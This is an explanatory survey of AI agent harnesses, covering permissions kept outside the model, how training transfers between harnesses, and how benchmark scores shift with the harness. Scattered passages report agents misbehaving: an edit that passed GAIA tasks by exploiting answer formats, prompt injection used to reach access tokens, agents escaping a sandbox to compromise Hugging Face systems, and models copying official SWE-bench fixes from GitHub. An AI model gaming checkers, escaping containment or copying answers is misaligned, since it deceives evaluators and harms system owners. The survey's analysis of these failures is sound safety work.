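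The comparison also has no training-only version, and training always came second, with the benefit of extra attempts. On the legal task, the training program computed rewards by running scripts on the test cases, so 70.1% isn't a score on unseen cases. Hebbar and colleagues warn that the harness and the weights are both fitted to one checker, and that the pair may do well on it yet fail when either part changes. A simple form of this problem occurred in HarnessX, where one edit passed some GAIA tasks by exploiting the format of the expected answers.

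### Functions that can't move into the weights

Several parts of the harness remain necessary no matter how well a model plans. *Scaling Managed Agents* helps identify them because its purpose was to find interfaces that would outlast any particular harness.

The harness still has to execute actions, because the model can only request them. In Anthropic's design, if the isolated environment that runs the commands crashes, the harness reports an error and the model can request a new environment. Training can improve how the model responds to the crash, but it can't provide the environment.

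The harness still has to store the state of a task. Anthropic logs every event in storage separate from the context window and the program that runs the agent loop. If that program crashes, a new copy reads the log and resumes from the last event. The model can also reread events that compaction removed from its context. Updating the weights during a task wouldn't replace the log, because a training step shifts probabilities and doesn't store an exact record of which edit broke which test. The same weights also serve many customers, whose records have to stay separate.

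The harness still has to give the model current information. Training can teach a model how invoicing programs usually work, but not what `dates.py` contains after a colleague changed it this morning or whether the tests pass now. Feedback can also be limited by what the model can perceive. In the music program, Claude couldn't hear what it had composed, so the evaluator helped less with musical taste than with broken buttons.

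**Credentials.** A model could memorise a password, but anyone able to prompt the model might extract it, and replacing it would require more training. Anthropic originally ran model-written code in the same environment as access tokens. An attacker who hid instructions in text the model would read only had to get it to look in that environment to find the tokens. The company now keeps tokens where that code can't reach them. For many tools, a proxy outside the environment fetches the credential and makes the call.

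Anthropic considered narrowing each token's permissions, but thought this relied too much on assumptions about what Claude couldn't do with a limited token. Better models undermine those assumptions too. The harness could be simplified when the assumption behind context resets became outdated, but here it needs to be stronger.

### Why permissions are different

A model can learn to respect a permission, and in that sense the permission could move into the weights. Suppose a developer trains the bug-fixing agent to ask before sending changes to the shop's live system, then removes the approval check from the harness. The agent may ask every time, but if it ever doesn't, nothing outside the model will stop the change.

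In the earlier notation, the probability that the harness carries out action a in state s is

P(a happens | s) = π_θ(a | s) · g(a)

where g(a) is 1 if the access controls allow the action and 0 if they block it. Training can make π_θ(a|s) very small in the situations it covers. It can't guarantee the same in every other situation, such as one in which a web page contains hostile instructions or a summary has dropped the user's original limits. If g(a) is 0, the action fails whatever the model writes. Deleting the check sets g(a) to 1 and leaves everything to π_θ. McAteer puts it in a sentence: "A model that absorbs permissions into itself has dissolved permissions." Shaket (2026), in *Agent harness engineering*, likewise argues that infrastructure must enforce permissions even as capabilities move into the model.

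The model's disposition still matters because access controls are crude, and an agent with permission to edit the invoicing code could still delete a useful test. Approval requests also use up people's attention. Wu remembers reading every one closely when Claude Code first came out, while Shihipar no longer remembers pressing "allow" now that the product has an automatic mode. Wu says outside testers have attacked this mode with malicious inputs. If a separate system decides which actions to allow, the limit remains outside the acting model. A second model in that role could still share the first one's blind spots, much as Rajasekaran's evaluator at first found real faults and then approved the work anyway.

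The lines deleted from Claude Code's prompt were guidance to the model, not outside constraints in this sense. Shihipar says that Anthropic originally gave the model strong guidance to avoid disasters such as deleting files, and has since found that it can remove many of these constraints. Guidance in a prompt works only through π_θ, so Anthropic was relying on the model's judgement both before and after removing it. Removing a sandbox or an approval check would be different, because these limit the model's actions from outside π_θ.

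An outside constraint can fail as well. Shaket's example is the July 2026 incident in which AI agents under evaluation escaped their sandbox and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems. Automatic harness editing can also remove a constraint. Chen and colleagues let their editor change every part of the harness, including the rules that stop an agent from overspending. Their final check tests whether an edit runs and doesn't break tasks the agent had already solved, so an edit that loosened a spending limit could pass. Their design allows for human approval of risky edits, but they didn't use it in their experiments.

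## Whether the training carries over to a different harness

Developers usually test a trained model in the harness they trained it in, but customers may run it in another. A model that learned to fix bugs through one command-line program might be used in a rival's code editor, where the tool names, the way old steps are summarised and the format for submitting a repair are all different. Most of the improvement should carry over if the model learned how to fix bugs. If it learned habits fitted to one interface, such as waiting for the harness to rerun the tests, the improvement may disappear, or the model may do worse than before training.

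### Train in one harness, test in another

An experiment can separate general competence from interface habits by holding the tasks fixed and changing only the harness. Let Q_AB be the score of a model trained in harness A and tested in harness B, and let Q_0B be the untrained model's score in B. The share of the improvement that carries over is

(Q_AB − Q_0B) / (Q_AA − Q_0A)

Suppose an untrained model fixes 20% of a set of bugs in either harness, A or B, and training in A raises this to 50% in A and 35% in B. The gain is 30 points in A and 15 in B, so half of it carried over. A share near 1 suggests that the model learned general competence, and a share near 0 suggests that it learned interface habits. A negative share means training in A made the model worse in B.

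The formula needs the untrained scores because the same model can do far better in one harness than in another. In *Learning What vs. Learning How*, Lee, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) ran an untrained 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B, on MedAgentBench, a benchmark of clinical tasks. The model's success rate ranged from about 4% to 36% depending on the harness.

### Practising the interface without the task

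Lee and colleagues divide an agent's skill into task competence (knowing how to solve the problem) and interface competence (being able to carry out the solution through a particular harness). An agent that has traced the invoice bug to `dates.py` but writes its edit in a format the harness rejects has only task competence.

In one experiment, Qwen3-4B was trained to imitate recordings of a larger model, Qwen3-32B, succeeding at tasks in three harnesses. Training on recordings from a single harness improved the small model's score in that harness but could push its score in others close to zero. Training on recordings from all three largely prevented this collapse in a fourth harness that was absent from the training data.

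A model that collapses on the other interface might have forgotten the task or only how to operate that interface. To tell these apart, Lee and colleagues devised "harness rehearsal", in which the instructions include the solution. For the invoice bug, a rehearsal prompt would tell the model to open `dates.py`, replace one given line with another and submit. The model would practise the harness's commands while learning little about leap years. The table shows the 4B model's results on BFCL V3, a benchmark of multi-step function calls.

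| Training | Tasks solved in the target harness (%) |
|---|---|
| Successful runs from other harnesses | 8.5 |
| Rehearsal in the target harness | 32.5 |
| Both | 58.8 |

If the two kinds of training had independent effects that added up, the combination would have reached at most 41%, the sum of the two scores. The extra 18 points suggest that the model had learned things in the other harnesses that it couldn't use until it had practised in this one. So knowledge of a task can carry over to a new harness even when the model first scores low there.

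Reinforcement learning lowered scores in other harnesses less than imitation did. When Lee and colleagues trained with GRPO in a single harness, scores in the others didn't fall much and sometimes rose. This may be partly because their imitation stage trained the model on every token in a recording, including the harness's own messages, so the model learned to predict one harness's output as well as to act on it. The GRPO runs masked those messages. By default, though, they started from the model that had already imitated recordings from three harnesses, so they are weaker evidence about a model that has only seen one.

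### A habit of relying on saved variables

Some agents act by writing Python code, which an interpreter runs. A persistent interpreter keeps variables between turns, while a stateless one clears them. In *Evaluating Agents Across Runtime Contracts*, May, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) studied whether a model learns from its training examples to expect one kind or the other.

In the main task, the agent gets several dozen items with hidden properties. It inspects them, records what it finds in a table, and chooses the most valuable set it can within a weight limit. The agent can solve the task with either interpreter, but with a stateless one it has to print its table or rebuild it.

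May and colleagues collected successful runs on the same 1,000 puzzles with each interpreter. They trained a separate copy of Qwen3-8B to imitate each set, without reinforcement learning, and tested both copies with both interpreters. They also varied the maximum number of tool calls per block of code. The scores below are fractions of the best possible value, averaged over 25 new puzzles.

| Interpreter in training | Interpreter in testing | Cap of 80 calls | Cap of 25 calls |
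|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent | Persistent | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Persistent | Stateless | 0.61 | 0.07 |
| Stateless | Stateless | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Stateless | Persistent | 0.23 | 0.12 |

With the loose cap, moving the persistent-trained model to a stateless interpreter mostly wasted computation. The model kept referring to variables that no longer existed, then inspected the items again, and used 4.4 times as many tokens as it did with the interpreter it had trained on. With the tight cap, the harness cut off each inspection partway, the interpreter erased the partial table, and the model started again from the top. It made an average of 681 inspections per puzzle but saw only about 26 different items.

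In the last row of the table, the stateless-trained model did worse with a persistent interpreter, even though that interpreter can do everything a stateless one can. The prompt identified the interpreter, so the model had the information it needed to adapt. However, May and colleagues also changed the prompt's instructions and examples, and the unfamiliar prompt may explain some of the drop.

When May and colleagues preserved the variables after each interruption by the cap, the persistent-trained model recovered only 17% of the lost quality. When they also told the model which variables had survived, it restarted after 31% of interruptions instead of 86%, but its score didn't improve. The model seems to have learned to use saved variables without learning how to resume an interrupted job.

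The tighter cap also widened the gap for Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. May and colleagues didn't detect the same effect in two other kinds of puzzle, where the agents rarely or never reached the cap. A mismatch between training and deployment can therefore go unnoticed until an unrelated limit makes it visible.

### Changing the task as well as the interface

Other studies of transfer move the agent to a new environment, which changes both what it has to do and how it acts. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. They trained each model separately in WebShop, ALFWorld, a search environment (SearchQA), a Minecraft crafting game (TextCraft) and a grid world (BabyAI), then tested every trained model in all five.

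The 3B models gained an average of 51 points in the environment they had trained in and 3.3 in the other four. The 7B models gained 41 and 3.4. The abstract of the conference version, *Does Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, calls the transfer "unstable", which is a good description because individual results varied widely around these small averages. For example, training on search questions raised the 7B model's WebShop score from 28.6% to 47.1%. The untrained model tended to paste the whole shopping request into the search box, while the trained one had learned to search for the key details. That skill works in both environments even though their commands differ.

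Training in BabyAI lowered the same WebShop score to 10.3%. Xi and colleagues blame BabyAI's interface, which lists the valid actions at every step. They think the model came to depend on the list and couldn't choose valid actions without it.

Their own results fit this explanation poorly. None of the other four environments provides such a list, yet the BabyAI-trained 7B model improved in two of them and lost less than 2 points in a third. The 3B model, trained with the same lists, raised its WebShop score from 15.3% to 28.4%.

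A student project at Stanford tested the explanation by training a 3B model in BabyAI with the list and again without it. Both versions rose from 27% to about 32% on BabyAI. Each scored 4 to 5 points lower without the list at test time, so training with the list made the model hardly more dependent on it. Both solved one ALFWorld game in 80, the same as the untrained model.

This course project had only one training run per condition, and it neither confirms nor refutes the explanation. Its ALFWorld scores were already too low to fall much, and it didn't test the 7B model or WebShop, where the large drop occurred. Nobody has yet shown what caused that drop.

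In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) studied which properties of a training environment help a model keep its abilities in other environments. They trained Llama-3.1-8B in one environment at a time and tested it in three others. Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, prepared the model for ScienceWorld better than ALFWorld did, although ALFWorld is far more similar to ScienceWorld. Liu and colleagues attribute this to how much information the agent has to read at each step and how much planning the tasks require.

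Four environments are too few to establish such a pattern, but Liu and colleagues also tested an intervention. Adding small amounts of irrelevant text to what the agent saw during training improved its performance in other environments. This change is easy to make, and it plausibly works by making it harder for the model to succeed by always looking in the same place. Having the model reason step by step during training also helped. A preliminary round of imitation training preserved performance in the environments it covered but worsened it in those it left out.

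### Matching the harness or varying it

A developer can avoid the transfer problem by training the model in the harness that customers will use. But a commercial harness is a large program not designed for training, and its source code may be secret. *Polar* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by placing a proxy between the harness and the model. The harness sends its usual requests, as if to a commercial model. The proxy passes them to the model in training and records the exact tokens the model writes, along with their probabilities. The developer then trains the model on these tokens as usual, without changing the harness's code.

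Xu and colleagues used GRPO on 293 software tasks to train four copies of Qwen3.5-4B, each in a different coding harness. They then tested each copy on SWE-bench Verified in the harness it had trained in.

| Harness | Before training (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 3.8 | 26.4 |
| Claude Code | 29.8 | 34.6 |
| Qwen Code | 34.6 | 35.2 |
| Pi | 34.2 | 40.4 |

These results help explain what training in a particular harness adds, but they don't measure transfer, because no copy changed harness. In Qwen Code, its own developer's harness, the untrained model could already fix about a third of the bugs, so a lack of programming ability can't explain its 3.8% in Codex. Most of the 22.6-point gain in Codex probably came from learning to operate Codex. Even after training, the model did worse in Codex than it had in Qwen Code before training. The 0.6-point gain in Qwen Code could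 easily be due to chance.

Developers disagree about whether to train in production harnesses. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes models trained by reinforcement learning in the harness that customers use, after an imitation stage that included 1.3 billion tokens of runs from other harnesses. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) argues that production harnesses are poorly suited to reinforcement learning because their prompts contain many rules that the reward doesn't measure, so a model rewarded only for completing the task can learn to ignore them. Its developers instead built small harnesses from interchangeable parts and trained across many combinations.

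The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes mixing mini-SWE-agent, for a clean training signal, with products such as Claude Code and Codex, for variety. It warns that a model trained in one harness may rely on that harness's cues for when to reflect and stop, and then fail to plan in a harness without those cues.

Controlled studies have so far found that training in several harnesses has limited benefit in a new one. In *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents* (2026), this training produced modest gains over imitation in the training harnesses and no significant gain in a held-out one. The choice of harness affected scores much more than the training did.

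*HarnessBandit* (2026) describes a way to choose which of six harnesses to train a model in next, based on how much the model is learning in each and how much that seems to help in the others. On new tasks in a new harness, the resulting 2-billion-parameter model was more likely than the untrained one to solve a task at least once in three attempts, but no more likely to solve it all three times, which it did on 26.7% of tasks. This suggests that reliability carried over less well than occasional success.

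*Harness-S* (2026) reports a better result with a method that uses variants of the training harness to help the model complete tasks it had failed, then trains it to solve them in the original harness. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way still outperformed models trained by other methods in two outside harnesses, Claude Code and OpenClaw, but it scored lower in both than in its training harness.

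### From office work to software repair

Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) report the most surprising transfer in *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*. They trained Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, a model with 122 billion parameters, on 363 long tasks involving spreadsheets, documents, calendars, browsers and similar tools, but no software engineering. They first trained it to imitate 3,000 high-scoring runs by Kimi K2.6, then used reinforcement learning on the same tasks.

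Its score on held-out office tasks rose from 10.0% to 27.5%. It also rose from 20.5% to 26.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of repairs to real code repositories, and from 44.9% to 47.7% on Terminal-Bench 2. The SWE-Bench Pro gain is about two and a half times the standard error for two independent tests on 731 tasks, so it is unlikely to be due to luck in the testing. However, Mehta and colleagues did only one training run and don't claim statistical significance.

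The model also worked differently on those 731 tasks. It ran a formal test in 73.3% of its attempts, up from 37.5%. It repeated lookups less often and added an average of 112 lines of code instead of 416. The reward had no specific term for running tests, though it gave badly scoring runs some credit for using tools and finishing normally. *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper on the same model, attributes the improvement to better habits of choosing goals, keeping track of the situation, sticking to the main objective and checking the result.

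Checking finished work is a general skill that should carry over when both the task and the interface change. But the experiment can't separate the effects of the two training stages, so the model may have learned these habits by imitating Kimi K2.6 rather than through reinforcement learning. The office tasks also gave the model practice with the command-line terminal, one of the main tools of software repair.

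### Model size and prior knowledge

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and work out their own hands from hints. A scaffold, the program around the model, can do some of this deduction and put the results in the prompt. *Playing with Fire*, a workshop paper at the ICML 2026 machine-learning conference, compares reinforcement learning in scaffolds that differ in how much they reveal to the model and how much reasoning they leave to it.

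A 4-billion-parameter model improved a lot at Hanabi in the scaffolds that supplied plenty of information, but it failed in a held-out scaffold that required basic knowledge of the game. Further training in one scaffold could also make it worse in another it had trained in. A 120-billion-parameter model that was already better at Hanabi received comparable training, and its gains carried over consistently to every held-out scaffold.

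The small model may have learned to use deductions the scaffold made for it, much as the small SkillRL model came to depend on its library of advice. The study concludes that transfer depends on how well a model knows the task before reinforcement learning begins. That is plausible, but the 120B model was both larger and better at Hanabi, so the comparison can't separate the effect of size from that of prior knowledge.

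Other experiments suggest that size matters mainly because larger models tend to have learned more. Going from 3B to 7B made almost no difference to the average transfer that Xi and colleagues measured, though that is a narrow range. Lee and colleagues raised a 4B model's score in the target harness from 8.5% to 58.8% by adding practice with the interface. In the Polar experiments, an untrained 4B model performed competently in three harnesses and very poorly in a fourth. A model needs to have learned both the task and the interface, and a small model can learn the interface with training.

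*Playing with Fire* also describes an attempt to teach the weaker model some of what it lacked. The researchers built 10,000 exercises in working out what each player could know about the hidden cards, which the untrained model almost never solved in one attempt. Practice on these exercises didn't give the model a skill it could use immediately in another scaffold. But when the researchers then trained it to track the game and rate moves together, it reached the original model's reward level in about half as many steps. Its success rate on hard logic problems unrelated to Hanabi, with eight attempts allowed, also rose from 15% to 37%, and further Hanabi training raised it to 61%. A test in an unfamiliar scaffold would have missed the faster learning, which appeared only when training resumed.

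## The same model measured in different harnesses

A trained model's score depends on the harness an evaluator runs it in, even though its weights stay fixed. Evaluators often choose between a native harness, which the developer trains and ships the model with, and a generic harness, which is minimal and the same for every model compared. On a set of puzzle games, changing the harness raised one model's score from 62.7% to 99.9%. On bug-fixing tests, changing the harness has usually moved scores by a few points, about as much as they vary between runs of the same test.

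### Two settings on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar two-dimensional puzzle games, run by ARC Prize. The model receives each frame as text and chooses an action, without being told the rules or the goal. The score compares the number of actions the model takes with the number people took, so solving a game in more actions earns a lower score.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol officially scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of this low score to the official harness, which deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness deleted the oldest messages too. An agent fixing the invoice bug under these rules would see that it had opened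 `dates.py` but not why, and after enough test logs it would lose the record of opening the file too.

OpenAI reran the public games, retaining the model's reasoning and using compaction instead of deletion. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many output tokens because it no longer had to work out the game again at every turn. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the same scale. It reports one score for both changes together, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

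OpenAI also says it trains its models with both settings on, as in the compaction training described earlier, and uses both in ChatGPT and Codex. The official harness therefore put the model in a situation it hadn't practised. This is similar to what happened to the agents that learned to rely on saved variables and then lost them. But forgetting its own plans would handicap any player, regardless of its training. Separating the effect of training from the effect of forgetting would take a second model, trained without retained reasoning and tested with and without it.

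The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% with the official score of 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The comparison favours OpenAI because the 38.3% comes from the public games, while official scores come from a separate Semi-Private set. In the same harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public set and 7.8% on the Semi-Private set.

François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, replied that general API settings were acceptable if every customer could use them and nobody had developed them for the benchmark. He ruled out harnesses that were built to solve ARC-AGI-3 or contained knowledge of its format. He conceded that using different settings for different providers created "a potential parity issue", but thought this was acceptable if evaluators reported the settings and the cost.

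### GPT-6 Astra in both harnesses

By September 2026, ARC Prize was running both kinds of test itself. Its Standard harness is the same for every provider and carries forward only the visible notes the model chooses to keep. Its Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's reasoning between requests, in a form outsiders can't read, and compacts long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results on the Semi-Private games at six reasoning settings.

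| Reasoning effort | Standard (%) | Provider Adapter (%) | Gap (points) | Standard cost ($ thousands) | Provider Adapter cost ($ thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 | 35.9 | 26 | 17 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 | 39.1 | 37 | 18 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 | 45.1 | 41 | 19 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | 59.8 | 48 | 19 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 | 80.5 | 38 | 21 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 | 61.5 | 50 | 23 |

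The two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings. When both harnesses use the same setting, the gap ranges from 36 points at maximum effort to more than 80 at low effort. Changing the effort setting moved the score by 45 points in the Standard harness but by only 3 in the Provider Adapter. Thinking harder evidently helps a lot when the model has to reconstruct the game at every turn, but adds little when it can build on its earlier reasoning, which also makes the whole test cost less.

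Astra did worse in the Standard harness at low effort than with no reasoning, and ARC Prize doesn't explain why. One possible reason is that without private reasoning the model works through problems in visible text, some of which remains as notes, while at low effort it does that work privately and loses it.

It isn't clear whether the Standard harness changed between July and September. ARC Prize's account of Astra doesn't mention a change. Its description of the harness matches OpenAI's in that the model keeps visible notes and loses private reasoning, but it omits the length limit on the history and the wording of the prompt. The rise in official scores from GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% to Astra's 62.7% could therefore be partly due to a change in the harness, which wouldn't affect the comparison between Astra's own two columns.

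### Better memory and new affordances

The Provider Adapter let Astra retain more information about the games it played, but the moves available to it stayed the same. A harness that lets the model run code makes a different kind of change, because it adds a new way to act. In a maze game, for instance, the model can write a program to search the possible routes instead of working through them in text.

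Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 5 achieved that score in a harness with a command line, file tools and the ability to run scripts. The model's official score is 30.16%. It wrote 734 scripts over 25 games in the Strands test. Strands makes the harness and ran the test itself. The number of games matches the public set, while the official score comes from the Semi-Private set, so the two scores aren't directly comparable.

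The Strands harness also improved the model's memory. It starts a new agent each time it needs a plan, but saves the current board and a full log of the game in files that the agent can search. Strands didn't report a run with the log but without the scripts, so its results don't show how much of the gain came from running code. The company describes the harness as the one its customers use in production, but the published code contains the benchmark's own action format, so Chollet's rule would probably exclude the harness from the official results.

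ARC Prize observed Astra using similar tools in PRO-LONG, a research harness that inspired part of Strands's design. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a navigation program, then added programs for combat and for moving patrols, and another to check its predictions against the game's actual behavior. ARC Prize treats such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, partly because its human testers had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad.

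Giving agents an extra capability can also invalidate a test. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, whose bugs come from public projects. In early runs with web access, DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the official fix from GitHub in 71% of their attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and blocked the network, because a high score would have shown only that the agents could find the answer.

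### Coding harnesses compared with reruns

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks the model has a 50% chance of completing. It usually uses two general harnesses of its own. One is a plain ReAct loop. The other, Triframe, has one copy of the model give advice before every action, several propose actions, and others rate the proposals. In February 2026, METR tested Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex to check whether its own harnesses were limiting models' performance.

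Neither Claude Code nor Codex had a clear advantage over the scaffold it was compared with. When METR repeatedly resampled its results and recomputed the time horizons, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%. Claude Code didn't seem to be short of tokens, since quadrupling its budget to 32 million barely changed the result.

Some failures came from behaviour that suits a product used interactively. At the end of many runs, GPT-5 in Codex offered to do further work, such as saving its changes to git, though no user was there to accept. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code reached the last step of a four-step plan before noticing that its solution was poor, then submitted it anyway. METR's result therefore doesn't rule out that these products are better for ordinary users. METR also used GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex, which may suit the Codex harness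 better, but METR doubts that switching models would have doubled the time horizon.

Liu and Han compared the effect of changing the harness with the variation between identical runs. They ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, and repeated runs with nothing changed. The table shows some of their results on the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Each number counts the tasks solved in one run.

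| Model | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36, 37, 36 | 37 | 38 |
| HY4-Preview | 23, 24 | 26, 24 | 21, 24 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 11, 10 | 15, 13 | 11, 11 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 24, 23 | 21, 20 | 27, 27 |

For most models, changing the harness altered task outcomes about as often as a rerun did. The median was 13% of these tasks in both cases. On a larger set of 445 tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 points across four models, even though mini-SWE-agent gives the model only a command line.

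The exceptions didn't all favour the same harness. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent, with consistent results across both runs. On the larger set, Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses. This gap coincided with replies that hit the output limit, which OpenCode didn't prompt the model to continue. A few lines of code may fix a fault like this, even though it can look like a deep mismatch between model and harness.

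The harness had a larger effect on cost. For some models, the most expensive harness cost less than 10% more than the cheapest, but for another it cost three to four times as much. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev found the same pattern with two other models on command-line tasks. Each model's success rates differed by 0 to 8 points between harnesses, while the tokens it used per solved task differed by up to a factor of 40.

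Liu and Han also calculated how large a difference such tests can detect. A test with 45 tasks detects a real gap of a dozen points only about half the time, while one with 445 tasks detects a gap of about 5 points four times in five. Many published claims about harnesses, in both directions, rest on single runs of fewer tasks than that.

### The native advantage in Ramp's test

Ramp, a business software company, tested models in their native harnesses and in a generic one with only a command line. The blog post *Smart models probably don't need their own harness* (micjm, 2026) picks out the models that lost the most and the least performance in the generic harness. The ability scores come from an index published by the firm Artificial Analysis.

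| Model | Ability index | Native (%) | Generic (%) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52 | 67.8 | 71.2 | +3.4 |
| Fable 5.2 | 62 | 73.4 | 73.0 | −0.4 |
| Muse Wonder | 41 | 58.6 | 57.8 | −0.8 |
| Grok 4.7 | 35 | 64.4 | 55.4 | −9.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 21 | 52.4 | 42.6 | −9.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 42 | 70.4 | 60.6 | −9.8 |

The choice of harness reversed the ranking of two leading models. GPT-6.1 Terra scored 2.6 points higher than Opus 5.5 when each ran in its own harness, but 10.6 points lower when both ran in the generic one.

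These percentages are all multiples of 0.2, which is consistent with a test of 500 tasks. If Ramp used that many, the difference between two independent runs has a standard error of about 3 points. In that case, Terra's drop is too large to be due to chance, but the rise for Opus 5.5 could easily be.

Across 13 models, micjm found that more able models tended to lose fewer points in the generic harness (p = 0.051). Ability accounted for about 30% of the variation, leaving most of it unexplained. In the table, Muse Wonder and GPT-6.1 Terra have almost the same index score, yet one lost less than a point and the other nearly ten.

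### CORE-Bench and its corrections

The best-known large difference comes from CORE-Bench Hard, in which an agent must reproduce particular results from a published paper using the paper's code and data. The benchmark's developers had built a common harness, CORE-Agent, to compare models on equal terms, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% in it. In December 2025, the researcher Nicholas Carlini ran the same model in Claude Code, and the developers confirmed a score of 78%, as they explain in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*.

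The developers then found that the benchmark had been marking correct answers wrong. Some results were exactly reproducible, so the automatic grader allowed no margin and rejected answers with tiny rounding differences. Other questions had more than one valid reading. They accepted the model's answers on eight tasks and removed a ninth, whose data was no longer online. This raised the score in Claude Code from 78% to 95%. The 42% score comes from the old grading, so the fair comparison is with 78%, though people sometimes compare it with 95%.

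Other Claude models showed smaller gaps. Switching from CORE-Agent to Claude Code raised Sonnet 4.5 from 44% to 62% and Sonnet 4 from 33% to 47%, but lowered Opus 4.1 from 51% to 42%. The project's leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, lists a single run for each of these pairings. With 45 tasks, the standard error of a difference is about 10 points, so the drop for Opus 4.1 could be chance, but the 36-point gain for Opus 4.5 is very unlikely to be.

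The picture changed again after a more thorough repair of the benchmark. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, corrected 15 faulty tasks, closed shortcuts in 20, and added 10 new tasks. On the resulting 39 tasks, the harnesses compare like this:

| Model | CORE-Agent (%) | Native harness (%) | OpenCode (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.1 | 89.7 | 82.1 |
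| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 92.3 | 82.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.3 | 94.9 | 84.6 |

For Opus 4.5, the 36-point gap has shrunk to three tasks, even though the model had extended reasoning in Claude Code and none in CORE-Agent. For Opus 4.6, the generic harness was ahead. A good part of the original gap may therefore have come from faulty tasks that penalised one harness more than the other, but the revision changed too many things at once to tell how much.

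GPT-5.4 now has the large gap, and in this case there is evidence about the cause. In CORE-Agent, it tried to read 56% of its answers from an image of a chart, compared with 1% in Codex, where it usually took them from the program's printed output. Reading a chart worked well after the paper's code had run properly, but only about half the time when the agent had abandoned that code. More generally, agents that repaired the cause of a fault succeeded in 95% of cases, compared with 68% for those that rewrote the program from scratch. CORE-Agent runs used direct repairs much less often than Codex runs.

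GPT-5.4 did far better in OpenCode than in CORE-Agent, even though OpenCode isn't OpenAI's product. At the same high reasoning setting, it scored 97.4% in Codex, about 13 points higher than in OpenCode. Training in Codex might explain those 13 points, but it can't explain most of the gap between Codex and CORE-Agent. CORE-Agent seems to have led GPT-5.4 to use poor strategies, which the Claude models either avoided or succeeded despite using.

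A model can also get the same score in two harnesses while solving different tasks. Opus 4.5 solved 82.1% of the 39 tasks in CORE-Agent and the same share in OpenCode, but it solved 12 tasks in only one of the two. Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 each solved every task in at least one of the harnesses tested. Some of this would also happen with repeated runs in one harness, since each run gives the model another chance.

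### Broader comparisons

Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Bench*, tested ten models in seven harnesses on 274 office, data and software tasks. They divided each task into modules and scored the finished files with

Q = g · Σ_j w_j x_j

where x_j is 1 if module j passes every check and 0 otherwise, w_j is the module's share of the marks, and g drops to 0 if the agent does something forbidden, such as disclosing sensitive data. For nine of the ten models, the best and worst harnesses differed by 5.0 to 9.5 points in average score. For the tenth, Qwen3.8-27B, they differed by 39.2.

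Much of the spread comes from one weak harness, Nanobot. Without it, the three GPT-5.6 models' scores vary by only 2.6 to 3.3 points. The percentage of tasks with full marks varies more, by 9.1 points across the seven harnesses for GPT-5.6 Sol. An agent can get the main decision in a task right in every harness but leave a supporting document unfinished in some of them.

Yao and colleagues ran each combination of model and harness once, but they also checked whether the best harness for each model still did well on new tasks. They chose a harness for each model using one part of the benchmark and tested it on the rest. Compared with using the same harness for all models, this raised the share of full marks by about 2.6 points and left the average score almost unchanged. A user who picks the highest-scoring harness in a model's row should expect a much smaller benefit than the table suggests.

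Much larger effects appear in an analysis of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard by Gundlach, Brown and colleagues. They used results for 18 models on tests that include CORE-Bench, and asked whether the model or the harness better explained the scores. Their starting equation was roughly

logit(accuracy) = benchmark effect + β · log(price)

Here logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, and price is what the run cost. The fit explained about 52% of the variation, after adjusting for the number of terms. Adding a term for each harness improved the fit more than adding a term for each model.

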